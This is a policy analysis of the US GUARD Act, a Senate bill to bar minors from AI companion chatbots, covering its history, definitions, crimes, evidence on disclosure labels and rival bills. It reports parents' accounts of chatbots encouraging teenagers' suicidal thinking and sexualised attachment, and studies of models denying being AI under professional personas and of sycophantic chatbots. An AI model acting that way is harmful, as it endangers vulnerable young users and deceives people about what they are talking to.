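# The GUARD Act: the US Senate bill to bar minors from AI companions

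## How the bill began and where it stands in Congress

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) is a US Senate bill that would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions and require the companies offering them to verify that each user is an adult. It would require every chatbot open to the public to tell users that it is not human and provides no medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It would also create two federal crimes, punishable by fines, for making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it draws minors into sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide, self-harm or violence.

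In ordinary speech, an AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to for company. It plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, keeps that role across conversations, and often expresses affection. Character.AI users chat with characters that they or other users have created, while Replika gives each user a single artificial friend. The category has no clear boundary, because people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. One of the deaths that led to the bill followed months of conversation with ChatGPT.

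The bill has two versions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, filed the introduced version on 28 October 2025, and the amended version replaced it in committee on 30 April 2026. The official print of 11 May 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), shows the introduced version struck through and the amended version in italics. Commentary on the bill may refer to either version, so readers need to check which one it describes.

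### The hearing and the first draft

The bill grew out of a hearing on 16 September 2025 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on crime and counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs. Three parents testified. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Raine said that Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that over the following months it had become his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thinking. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after a long, sexualised attachment to a Character.AI character. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said that her teenage son had begun to harm himself after using the same service and now lived in a residential treatment centre.

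The panel also heard from Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, and from Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. No company testified. All three families had sued, and the hearing did not settle the central question in their lawsuits, which is how far a chatbot caused what happened. In *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*, the CQ-Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp attributed the causal claim to the parents, "who said" that chatbots had driven their children to self-harm or suicide. Hawley presents it as fact in his own statements.

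A draft was circulating within a month. On 14 October Axios, in *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*, reported on a memo describing a ban on companions for minors, a duty to disclose that companions are not human, and new crimes for companies whose companions produce sexual content for minors. Hawley was looking for partners in both parties and both chambers, and planned to take comments from outside groups before filing the bill. A person familiar with the plan told Axios that policy aimed at harm to children has a better chance of passing. That was a sensible judgment at the time, because although the White House and the Republican majority in Congress favoured AI development and had little interest in regulating it, children's safety online was one of the few subjects on which the parties agreed, and California had just passed a chatbot law.

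### Sponsors and the committee vote

Hawley introduced the bill two weeks later, at a press conference that bereaved parents attended. Four senators cosponsored it, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025): Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Mark Warner of Virginia, all Democrats, and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican. Blumenthal argued that the companies had forfeited any claim to regulate themselves.

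Seven more senators had signed on by 10 December, as Senator Hawley's office announced in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). Three were Republicans (Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee) and four were Democrats (Mark Kelly, Ruben Gallego, Maggie Hassan and Peter Welch). The bill's outside backers were also politically mixed, including the anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN, the National Parents Union, and the Christian conservative Family Research Council.

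As of its 11 May 2026 printing, the bill had 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and 6 Republicans. Including Hawley, 20 senators sponsor it, a fifth of the chamber. It is unusual for a Republican's bill to have more Democratic than Republican cosponsors in a Senate that Republicans control. Cosponsors have no formal power to bring a bill to a vote. The Republican leadership has that power, but fewer of its own members than Democrats have sponsored this bill.

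The Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 30 April 2026. Hawley offered a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text, and the committee approved that version 22 to 0. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

All 22 committee members, 12 Republicans and 10 Democrats, were in that count. The May print lists nine of them as sponsor or cosponsors. The other thirteen had not put their names to the bill, and some of their votes came with conditions. Alex Padilla of California voted yes but asked for more work on the data privacy section, and Ted Cruz of Texas had introduced his own chatbot bill that same week. A vote to send a bill out of committee does not bind a senator to support it on the floor. Blumenthal seemed to have this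 in mind when he warned, in Mollenkamp's account, that the industry would work against the bill behind the scenes "with armies of lawyers and lobbyists".

Some coverage of the vote gives the wrong date or outdated terms. Medill, the journalism school at Northwestern University, dated it to 29 April, but the official date is 30 April. Mollenkamp's report gives a fine of $100,000 and a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human, both from the introduced version. The amended version raises the maximum fine to $250,000 and drops the half-hourly reminder. Another Senate bill, S. 2544, is also called the GUARD Act. It is a crime and law enforcement bill that Britt introduced in July 2025. The tracking site wtfvote.us lists it under *GUARD Act* with Calendar No. 317, and a search by short title can easily turn up the wrong bill.

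### The House companion

On the day of the committee vote, Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8623. This parallel bill lets the House begin work without waiting for the Senate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Judiciary Committee and the Committee on Energy and Commerce, each to consider the parts within its jurisdiction. The chair of either committee can hold up the bill by not acting on it.

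Representative Foushee described the aim more broadly than her bill does. In her office's release, *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), she said that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots", but the release's summary limits the ban to companions. Moore's description was closer to the bill, referring to chatbots "that mimic romantic and social companionship".

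### What a place on the calendar means

Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, formally reported the Senate bill on 11 May 2026, and it went onto the Senate's Legislative Calendar as No. 406. He reported it "without written report", according to the bill's entry at wtfvote.us. In a written report, a committee explains what a bill's provisions mean and why it wants them. Agencies and courts often consult such reports when a law's wording is unclear. For this bill, they would have only the text, a short list of findings at its start, and senators' public statements.

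The calendar is a numbered list of measures that the Senate may take up. Measures are numbered in the order they were added, which does not determine when the Senate will consider them. A bill can wait there for more than a year. On 13 May 2026, the first entry in the U.S. Senate's *General Orders* (2026), the part of the calendar where most bills sit, was S. 9, a bill on school sports from Senator Tommy Tuberville. It had been on the list for sixteen months, since 8 January 2025.

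A bill leaves the list for a vote in one of two ways. The quicker is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks on the floor that the Senate pass the bill. If nobody objects, it passes, sometimes within minutes and without a recorded vote. Party leaders normally circulate the request to every office beforehand so that objections surface early. A bill with 20 sponsors and cosponsors and a clean committee vote is a natural candidate for this route, but any one of the 100 senators can block it by objecting, perhaps because they want the age checks rewritten or prefer a rival bill.

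The slow way starts with the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, who by custom decides what the Senate takes up. He moves to proceed to the bill. Senators can debate that motion without limit unless 60 of them vote for cloture, the procedure for ending debate, and they can do the same again on the bill itself. Each round takes days of floor time. The U.S. Senate's *Calendar of Business* (2026) for 12 January shows a typical case, a government spending bill awaiting a cloture vote at 5.30 that afternoon on the motion to proceed. The same page lists 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and 2 independents, so a contested bill needs votes from both parties. The GUARD Act could plausibly get 60 votes, but it is harder to get a leader to spend a week of floor time on it.

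Even if the Senate passes the GUARD Act, the House must pass identical text before the bill can go to the president, and it has no obligation to act. In January 2026 the Senate passed S. 1837, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Ten months later the House had still not taken it up (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

### Status in early December 2026

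The GUARD Act appears not to have moved since May, and no floor vote or request for unanimous consent has come to light. PYMNTS, in *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026), reported on 4 May that no floor vote had been scheduled. The last step listed on wtfvote.us is the bill's placement on the calendar, so the amended version is still the current text.

In the intervening months, Congress worked on other children's safety bills. At the end of June, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the House had passed its own package by 267 votes to 117. In August, a Senate committee approved four bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act, which still had to be reconciled with the House's version, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version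 Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* listed AI chatbots among the four bills' targets. The GUARD Act therefore competes for the Senate's attention with other legislation on AI chatbots. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described a Congress without consensus on AI and a president opposed to regulating it.

That leaves the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes one every year, so members try to attach measures that would not get floor time alone. On 17 November Mollenkamp reported that a different bill, by Hawley and Richard Durbin of Illinois, was in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, the package in which the committee in charge collects agreed additions. That bill, the STOP CSAM Act (CSAM commonly stands for child sexual abuse material), would let victims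 of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. It contains no ban on AI companions. In the same article, Mollenkamp mentions the subcommittee's work on chatbots but does not say that the GUARD Act is in the package.

Even the STOP CSAM Act's place in the defence bill is uncertain. The House's version lacks the provision on lawsuits, and negotiators for the two chambers had not published their common text by 5 December, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (anoni.net community, 2026). Until they do, nobody outside the talks can rule out a late addition of the GUARD Act, though there is no sign that anyone is seeking one.

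The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. Hawley could reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would carry a new number, need new cosponsors and go back to committee. Durbin, a current cosponsor and the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, retires in January and could not sign on again. If Congress did pass the bill in the last days of December, companies would still have until about the end of June 2027 to prepare, since both versions take effect 180 days after enactment.

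## Which chatbots the bill covers and what it forbids

The GUARD Act has one set of rules for all AI chatbots and stricter ones for AI companions. An AI chatbot is software that takes open-ended input and gives responses its makers did not fully determine in advance. Any company that offers one to the public would be subject to the bill's disclosure rules and its two criminal bans. An AI companion is a chatbot that also simulates a relationship of some kind with the user. Only companies that offer companions would have to check ages and turn minors away. The dispute over the bill's reach is therefore mostly about the definition of a companion, which the committee rewrote.

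### The two definitions of an AI companion

The U.S. Senate print of 11 May contains both.

| | Introduced version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Every companion must | give "adaptive, human-like responses" | simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user |
| It must also | be "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication, or "interpersonal or emotional interaction" | do one of two things: (A) show "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment" towards the user, or have "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user"; or (B) present a "persistent identity, persona, or character" and hold itself out as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity" |

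Under the introduced version, whether a chatbot counted as an AI companion depended on its designers' purpose. The first condition, human-like answers, excluded almost nothing, because nearly every current chatbot gives them. The second, the designers' purpose, depended on how broadly a court read "facilitate" and "interpersonal". Before the committee vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the bill, pointed out that a homework helper might say "good question" and a service bot might apologise for a problem with an order. On a broad reading, both facilitate interpersonal interaction.

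The amended version's opening condition is harder to meet, but it is ambiguous. If "sustained" describes both the relationship and the emotional interaction, one sympathetic exchange falls outside the definition. If it describes only the relationship, a single emotional conversation may be enough. The grammar slightly favours the first reading, because "a sustained" appears once, before the whole phrase, but a cautious company lawyer would still plan for the second.

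A chatbot that meets this condition counts as a companion if it also fits either A or B in the table. The wording about emotional disclosures is unusual because it depends on what the user does, so a teenager who starts confiding in a chatbot can bring it closer to the definition even if the company changes nothing. The bill does not define "social entity".

The amended version also drops the word "designed". Under the bill as introduced, a company could have defended itself by showing that it built its product for some other purpose. Under the amended version, only the chatbot's behaviour matters. The new definition is narrower overall, but it may be wider for general assistants.

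### Four test cases

No court or agency has interpreted either definition. On a plain reading of the text, four familiar products come out like this.

| Product | Introduced version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play character app | Companion | Companion |
| General assistant in which a teenager confides nightly | Arguable, depending on the company's purpose | Probably a companion, at least in those conversations |
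| Airline service bot | Outside if it can discuss only the airline's business, otherwise arguable | Outside if it can discuss only the airline's business, otherwise probably outside |
| Homework tutor with a name and personality | Probably a companion | Unclear, depending on how it treats the pupil |

The character app clearly fits the amended definition because its characters persist, present themselves as fictional people and carry on relationships with users over weeks. An app that only narrated adventure stories might fall outside it, since a narrator need not have any relationship with the player.

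General assistants matter most because so many children use them. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) surveyed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, recruited online with their parents, and found that 90% had used ChatGPT and 58% a companion app. An assistant usually doesn't play a fictional character, but a teenager who describes her misery to it every night is making emotional disclosures. If it remembers the previous night and replies warmly, it is plausibly simulating a relationship. The company's best defence would be that the assistant gave information and referred her to a helpline without simulating a relationship.

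*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues for covering such assistants because most emotional support from AI happens outside dedicated companion apps, so laws limited to those apps protect only a small share of the people affected. It directs this criticism at SB 243, the California chatbot law of October 2025. The amended GUARD Act avoids part of the criticism by defining companions by their behaviour.

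That approach creates another difficulty, because the ban and the age checks apply to a product, while the behaviour in the definition may occur with only some users. The text supports two readings. If a few thousand teenagers confiding in an assistant make the whole assistant a companion, an adult who uses it only for spreadsheets will need an account and an age check. If only the confiding conversations count, the company has to detect them as they happen.

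Whether the bill covers the airline bot depends on an exception for narrow tools, which is identical in both versions. Software is not an AI chatbot if its responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and it is "unable to respond on a range of topics" outside a narrow purpose. A tool must meet both conditions to be exempt from the ban, the disclosure requirements and the criminal provisions.

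EFF maintains that even the amended definition could cover customer service bots, because companies build them to recognise frustration and respond with empathy. In the Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026), EFF's Maddie Daly gave airline and Amazon chats as examples. Neither of EFF's posts on the two versions discusses the exception, which would exempt many of these bots but not all. A service bot that runs on a general language model may have only an instruction to stay on topic, and if a customer can coax a recipe out of it, it is not "unable" to discuss recipes. EFF would still need to show that sympathy over a lost suitcase simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. A court could accept that argument, though it seems strained.

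The homework tutor is the hardest case to decide. One that covers every school subject can discuss a range of topics, so the exception probably does not apply. Its name and personality give it a persona, and if it appears as a cartoon owl it is arguably a fictional character. The remaining question is whether it meets the opening condition by simulating a relationship. It probably does if it asks about the pupil's day, remembers her friends' names and tells her it missed her, but probably not if it only marks algebra and adds "well done".

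Senators also disagree about the reach of the ban. Hawley told the committee that the bill does not ban chatbots altogether and called its approach "very modest", Duball reported in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Cruz, who voted for the bill, described the ban as applying to all chatbots, according to the Miami Herald. Hawley is right about the text, since minors could still use any chatbot that is not a companion. But Cruz's description could become true in practice if companies cannot tell which chatbots count as companions and block minors from all of them to be safe.

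Cruz's own bill avoids the problem by covering chatbots in general and listing exemptions, including customer service and educational services. Tori Hirsch, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, told the paper that such lists help, but that anything missing from them starts to look as if the law covers it.

### What every chatbot must disclose

The disclosure rules apply to adults as well as minors. At the start of each conversation, the chatbot must clearly tell the user that it is an AI and not a human. It need not repeat this, because the bill no longer requires a reminder every 30 minutes. Companies must also program the chatbot not to claim to be human or answer deceptively when asked by a user. This complicates role-play, because a chatbot playing a detective will naturally talk as if it were human. The words "when asked by a user" may limit the rule to direct questions,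 but a stricter reading would forbid any claim to be human.

A separate rule bars chatbots from presenting themselves, even indirectly, as licensed professionals such as therapists, doctors or lawyers. Chatbots must tell users that they do not provide such professional services and that users should consult a licensed professional. They must repeat this notice "at reasonably regular intervals", whereas they need to state only once per conversation that they are not human.

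Some models would need adjusting to comply. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) put questions about knowledge and expertise to 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and collected 19,200 responses. Under neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of responses. Telling them to play a professional lowered the figure to 36.2%. The study tested whether models disclosed being AI, not whether they claimed a licence, so it does not measure violations of the bill. The fix may be simple, since disclosure rose substantially when Diep explicitly permitted the models to say they were AI while in character.

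### Whether reminders change anything

Two large experiments suggest that telling people a chatbot is not human has little effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some saw a constant banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". Compared with seeing no banner, this made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood they felt, how sure they were of being in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Every difference was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, but the chatbot influenced people as much as it did without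 a banner.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found much the same with 1,500 British adults, who each had a short conversation with a chatbot arguing for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI. A label that also revealed the chatbot's instructions to persuade cut the shift to 6.3 points. People seem to respond to a notice when it tells them something they did not know. If so, the professional-advice notice could have more effect than the non-human one, though neither experiment tested this.

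Both experiments involved adults in a single conversation, and neither used a companion that people had known for months. But both kept the label on screen throughout, which is a stronger reminder than the one message the amended bill requires.

The most relevant experiment on children is more encouraging, but it changed the chatbot's whole style, so it can't isolate the effect of a reminder. Kim and colleagues gave their 11- to 15-year-olds two written conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose ideas classmates had ignored. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend ("I've got your back"). In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI does not have feelings. The children, who were reading someone else's chat rather than having their own, rated emotional closeness at 3.62 out of 5 for the friendly chatbot and 2.83 for the neutral one, a large drop. Their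 ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. Of those who gave a preference, 66.8% chose the friendly chatbot and 13.8% chose the neutral one. Those who chose the friendly one had, on average, more anxiety and poorer family relationships than those who chose the neutral one. A company that wanted to keep its most vulnerable users would have little reason to adopt the neutral style, and the bill does not require it.

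Knowing that a companion is artificial does not seem to prevent attachment either. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companions. The posts described guilt, grief and distress over companions their users knew were artificial. People who post about these feelings are not typical users, so the study cannot show how common they are.

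Reminders might even do harm, according to a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that many people confide in chatbots precisely because a machine will not judge them, and that an isolated person who is reminded that their one source of support is not human may feel lonelier. In the worst case, they suggest, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message. They base this argument on related research and a single case, and nobody has measured the risk. Together with the experiments, though, it suggests that the committee gave up little protection when it removed the half-hourly reminder. The notice at the start of a conversation is easy to provide and may help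 the few users who are confused about what they are talking to.

### The two crimes

The first crime concerns sexual content. Under the introduced version, a company committed it by designing, developing or offering a chatbot that it knew "poses a risk of soliciting" minors into sexually explicit conduct, or by recklessly ignoring that risk. Any general chatbot poses some risk of this. The wording therefore put companies that tested their models for the problem in a worse position than those that didn't, because they would have known more about the risk.

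Under the amended version, an offence requires that the chatbot actually engage minors in sexually explicit conduct, describe or simulate it to them erotically, or make certain erotic material available to them. The word "erotically" leaves room for sex education and frank answers to medical questions. The offence now covers only those who make a chatbot publicly available, so a firm that only supplies the underlying model for another company's app is probably safe from prosecution.

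The second crime concerns suicide, self-harm and violence. The introduced version covered chatbots that encouraged or promoted these to anyone. The amended version covers only chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors, and it adds homicide. Matthew Raine told the Senate that ChatGPT had encouraged his son's suicidal thinking. Under the amended version, a prosecutor with the same facts would need to prove that the chatbot solicited or induced the act. Soliciting may cover some encouragement, but a chatbot that agreed with a boy's despair without urging him to do anything would be harder to prosecute.

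Both crimes still require knowledge or reckless disregard, which means ignoring a known serious risk. A company would not be guilty because of one unforeseen conversation, but it might be if it kept offering a chatbot after repeated reports of the same behaviour. It would presumably also have to know, or recklessly ignore, that the users were minors, which would be harder to prove for a general assistant that never checks ages. The only punishment is a fine of up to $250,000 per offence.

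### Civil penalties and state law

The US Attorney General could sue over breaches of the ban, the age-check rules or the disclosure rules, seeking a court order, restitution and civil penalties. The rewrite raised the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, but otherwise weakened the Attorney General's position by removing a power to subpoena companies and forbidding regulations that impose any requirement the Act does not expressly authorise.

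Under the bill's text, only the federal government could collect fines, which run up to $250,000. State attorneys general could sue only for an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. EFF suggests otherwise when it describes the fines as "enforced by both federal and state officials", and Duball similarly does not separate federal from state enforcement. The bill gives families no right to sue.

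How much a company might owe depends on what counts as one violation, and the bill's only guidance is that each violation is separate. Suppose a company lets 1,000 minors use a companion, and each has 20 conversations with it. If the failure to keep them out is a single violation, the maximum penalty is $250,000, a small sum for a large company. If each minor counts as a violation, the maximum is 1,000 × $250,000, or $250 million. If each conversation counts, it is 20,000 × $250,000, or $5 billion. A court could impose far less than these maximums, but the range gives some support to EFF's prediction that companies, especially small ones, will block younger users from anything that resembles a companion.

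States could still impose fines under their own laws, because the bill preserves any state law "at least as protective of users" as the Act. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that New York's legislature had given final passage to a ban on companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The Act would probably not preempt (override) such a law.

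It is less clear whether California's SB 243 would remain in force. According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, it requires disclosure only when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, which is weaker than the federal rule. It also targets acute harms within a conversation. The GUARD Act does not specify whether to compare laws as a whole or rule by rule, and it does not state that weaker laws lapse. This may matter little for disclosures, since a company that followed the stricter federal rule would normally satisfy California's too.

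All these duties would begin at the end of the 180 days, with no exemption or extra time for small companies. On that day, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult.

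## Should minors be barred from AI companions altogether?

Under the text of the amended GUARD Act that the U.S. Congress printed in May, a company whose age check finds that a user is a minor must bar that user from every AI companion it offers to the public. The ban applies equally to an 8-year-old and to someone a week short of 18, and parents cannot waive it.

Some of the ban's opponents also want Congress to act. Ambrose (2026) argues against bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, but accepts that child suicides and other recent cases show a clear need for regulation. Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. The dispute is over whether Congress should bar minors from AI companions or let parents decide.

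### The case for a ban

Supporters argue that companies design AI companions to make users grow attached to the products, and that children and teenagers are less able than adults to resist. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, calls the products "predatory" and "dangerously designed". RAINN and many bereaved parents also support the bill. More than 400 parents, including Adam Raine's mother, Maria, and Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, wrote to the Judiciary Committee before its vote in April.

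Supporters also say the companies have had their chance. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" Blumenthal told the committee. Britt argued that machines that can solve some of humanity's hardest problems could also be made to stop drawing children into self-harm. In remarks published in *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2026), she said companies know they could add such guardrails and should do so without a law.

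Britt's argument does not by itself justify a ban. If companies can stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, Congress could require that and let minors keep their companions. The two crimes in the bill already give companies a reason to do so. To justify excluding every minor, supporters must also argue that an emotional bond with a chatbot is bad for children even if the chatbot never mentions sex or suicide. Senator Hawley's office comes close to arguing this when it lists "emotional companions" among the things from which the bill protects children, alongside abusive sexual content and inducement to self-harm.

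### The case for leaving it to parents

ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* objects that parents cannot consent to their child's use of a companion or register an account for the child, and that the bill treats a 13-year-old like a 16-year-old. ITIF would rather give parents better controls and more information about what companions discuss with children. Ambrose also proposes a "child flag", a setting that parents would switch on once per device to tell apps that the user is underage.

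In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley said that the families who testified were "all engaged parents" and that people blame them unjustly. That is a good response to anyone who thinks those parents were careless, but a weaker one to ITIF, because even an engaged parent may not know what a chatbot is telling their child at night. Better controls might have helped such a parent.

A harder problem with parental control is that it works best in families that already function well. In Kim and colleagues' survey, the children who preferred the friendly chatbot tended to have poorer family relationships. The children most drawn to companions may therefore be those whose parents are least likely to notice an alert, or those who would least want their parents reading their messages.

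Opponents also say that a ban would deprive children of benefits. According to ITIF, companions can act as tutors, coaches or therapists, and young people use them to get advice and practise social skills with less pressure than in person. ITIF also says that most young people treat them as tools and do not mistake them for friends, but it gives no figures. Even if that is right, teenagers can become attached to companions they know are artificial, as the Reddit posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues show.

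Just after voting for the bill, Cruz called for changes to the ban and praised the Alpha School in Texas, which he said had "produced extraordinary results using AI with kids", Medill News Service reported. Supporters can answer that minors could still use any chatbot that is not a companion. But a school's AI tutor might count as a companion depending on how it behaves, and the amended definition is unclear about a tutor with a name and a personality. An explicit exemption for educational products, like the one in Cruz's own bill, would remove that doubt.

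Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told Medill that a generation without access to these tools would grow up without the skills to use them. This is the weakest of the objections to the bill as written, because a teenager can learn to write, code or do research with AI without having an AI companion. The objection would be stronger only if companies responded to the bill's vague definition by blocking minors from general assistants too.

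### Two rival bills

On 28 April 2026, two days before he voted for the GUARD Act, Cruz introduced his alternative, the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407), with the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz and two other senators. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved an amended version by voice vote in August. The House passed the KIDS Act, a children's safety package of 14 measures, on 29 June. One of the measures, the SAFE BOTs Act, sets rules for chatbots.

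The table draws on the amended GUARD Act, the April text of the Cruz–Schatz bill (U.S. Congress, *CHATBOT Act*, 2026), and the summary of the House package in Bernard's *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (2026). Cruz described the August additions in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

| | GUARD Act, amended version | CHATBOT Act | KIDS Act chatbot rules |
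|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone offering an AI chatbot to the public, though the age checks and the ban apply only to AI companions | Services whose primary function is an AI chatbot, with exceptions that include customer service and education | Providers of AI chatbots, when minors use them |
| Under-13s | No companions | Chatbots only through a family account | No ban |
| Ages 13 to 17 | No companions | A parent must consent before the teenager opens an account | No ban |
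| What parents may do | Nothing | Withdraw consent; with a family account, also set time limits, read every conversation and limit the chatbot's memory | No powers in the chatbot rules |
| What companies may not do | Let minors use companions | Use a minor's personal data for targeted advertising | Let a chatbot claim to be a licensed professional |
| When a minor is suicidal | No duty to refer, though inducing suicide is a crime | Refer to crisis services and, with a family account, tell the parents (August version) | Give details of a crisis hotline |

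The CHATBOT Act covers ChatGPT whether or not it counts as a companion, because chatting is its primary function. Under that bill, Adam Raine would have needed a parent's consent to open an account, and if his parents had chosen a family account, they could have read his conversations with ChatGPT. Under the GUARD Act, a court would first have to decide whether his conversations had made ChatGPT a companion.

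But "primary function" may also leave a gap in the CHATBOT Act. People use Instagram mainly for things other than chatbots, so a chatbot inside it could fall outside the act. Britt, Hawley and Schatz were among the senators who wrote to Meta, Instagram's owner, after reports that its chatbots were having "sensual" conversations with children. The GUARD Act, by contrast, covers companions wherever companies offer them.

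The CHATBOT Act would also reduce teenagers' privacy considerably. A parent with a family account could read the full record of a 17-year-old's conversations, including any about sexuality or abuse at home. A teenager whose parent refuses consent or never answers would get no account at all. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, opposes the bill on behalf of EFF, which also opposes the GUARD Act. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* likewise criticises the consent rules. Parental control would therefore not satisfy the GUARD Act's civil liberties critics as a compromise.

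The bill has support from groups that rarely work together. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association, Concerned Women for America's lobbying arm and the AI safety group Encode AI as supporters.

The House's rules are much milder. A chatbot would have to tell minors that it is not a real person, give them crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours. Its provider would also need policies on violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling. A 14-year-old could still talk to an artificial boyfriend every night. California already requires much of this. Its SB 243 requires companies to respond to suicidal users and remind minors to take breaks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The crisis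 and content rules are likely to matter more than the disclosures, since people who see "this is AI" notices seem to respond to chatbots much as before.

Congress could pass the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act together. Minors would then lose access to AI companions, and parents would control their access to other chatbots. The House package faces more resistance in the Senate. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal called the package's revised text "dead in the Senate". White's *US House passes the KIDS Act* reported that Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell of Washington also argued that the package could affect existing lawsuits against technology companies. As of early December, no later vote on either rival bill was known.

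### Lobbying over chatbot laws

Blumenthal's warning about lobbyists was about Congress, but much of the public debate has taken place in the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. In the spring, Pluribus News' *Lawmakers weigh how best to safeguard kids on chatbots* described the technology industry and youth advocates urging legislators to take different approaches.

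Companies may support some rules that would still let minors use AI companions. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, for example, calls for a federal law that would require chatbots to state that they are not sentient, forbid gamified rewards for minors and set a procedure for questions about self-harm.

The details of a bill can matter more than its main rules. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined several similar state bills. Hawaii's would require a company to make certain disclosures to minors only if it had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of their age, and Arizona's requirements would apply only to account holders who are minors. Safety advocates told Transformer that such wording lets a company avoid its duties towards a user who is probably a child but has never said so. Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, objects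 to the same provisions for other reasons. The GUARD Act avoids the problem the safety advocates describe, at least for companions, by requiring companies to find out users' ages.

Families who want a chatbot law may be dissatisfied with the one that passes. After Colorado's governor signed a chatbot law, Cynthia Montoya, who blames a chatbot for her daughter Juliana's suicide, told CBS News that the law protected AI companies and did too little for children.

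### What the evidence can show

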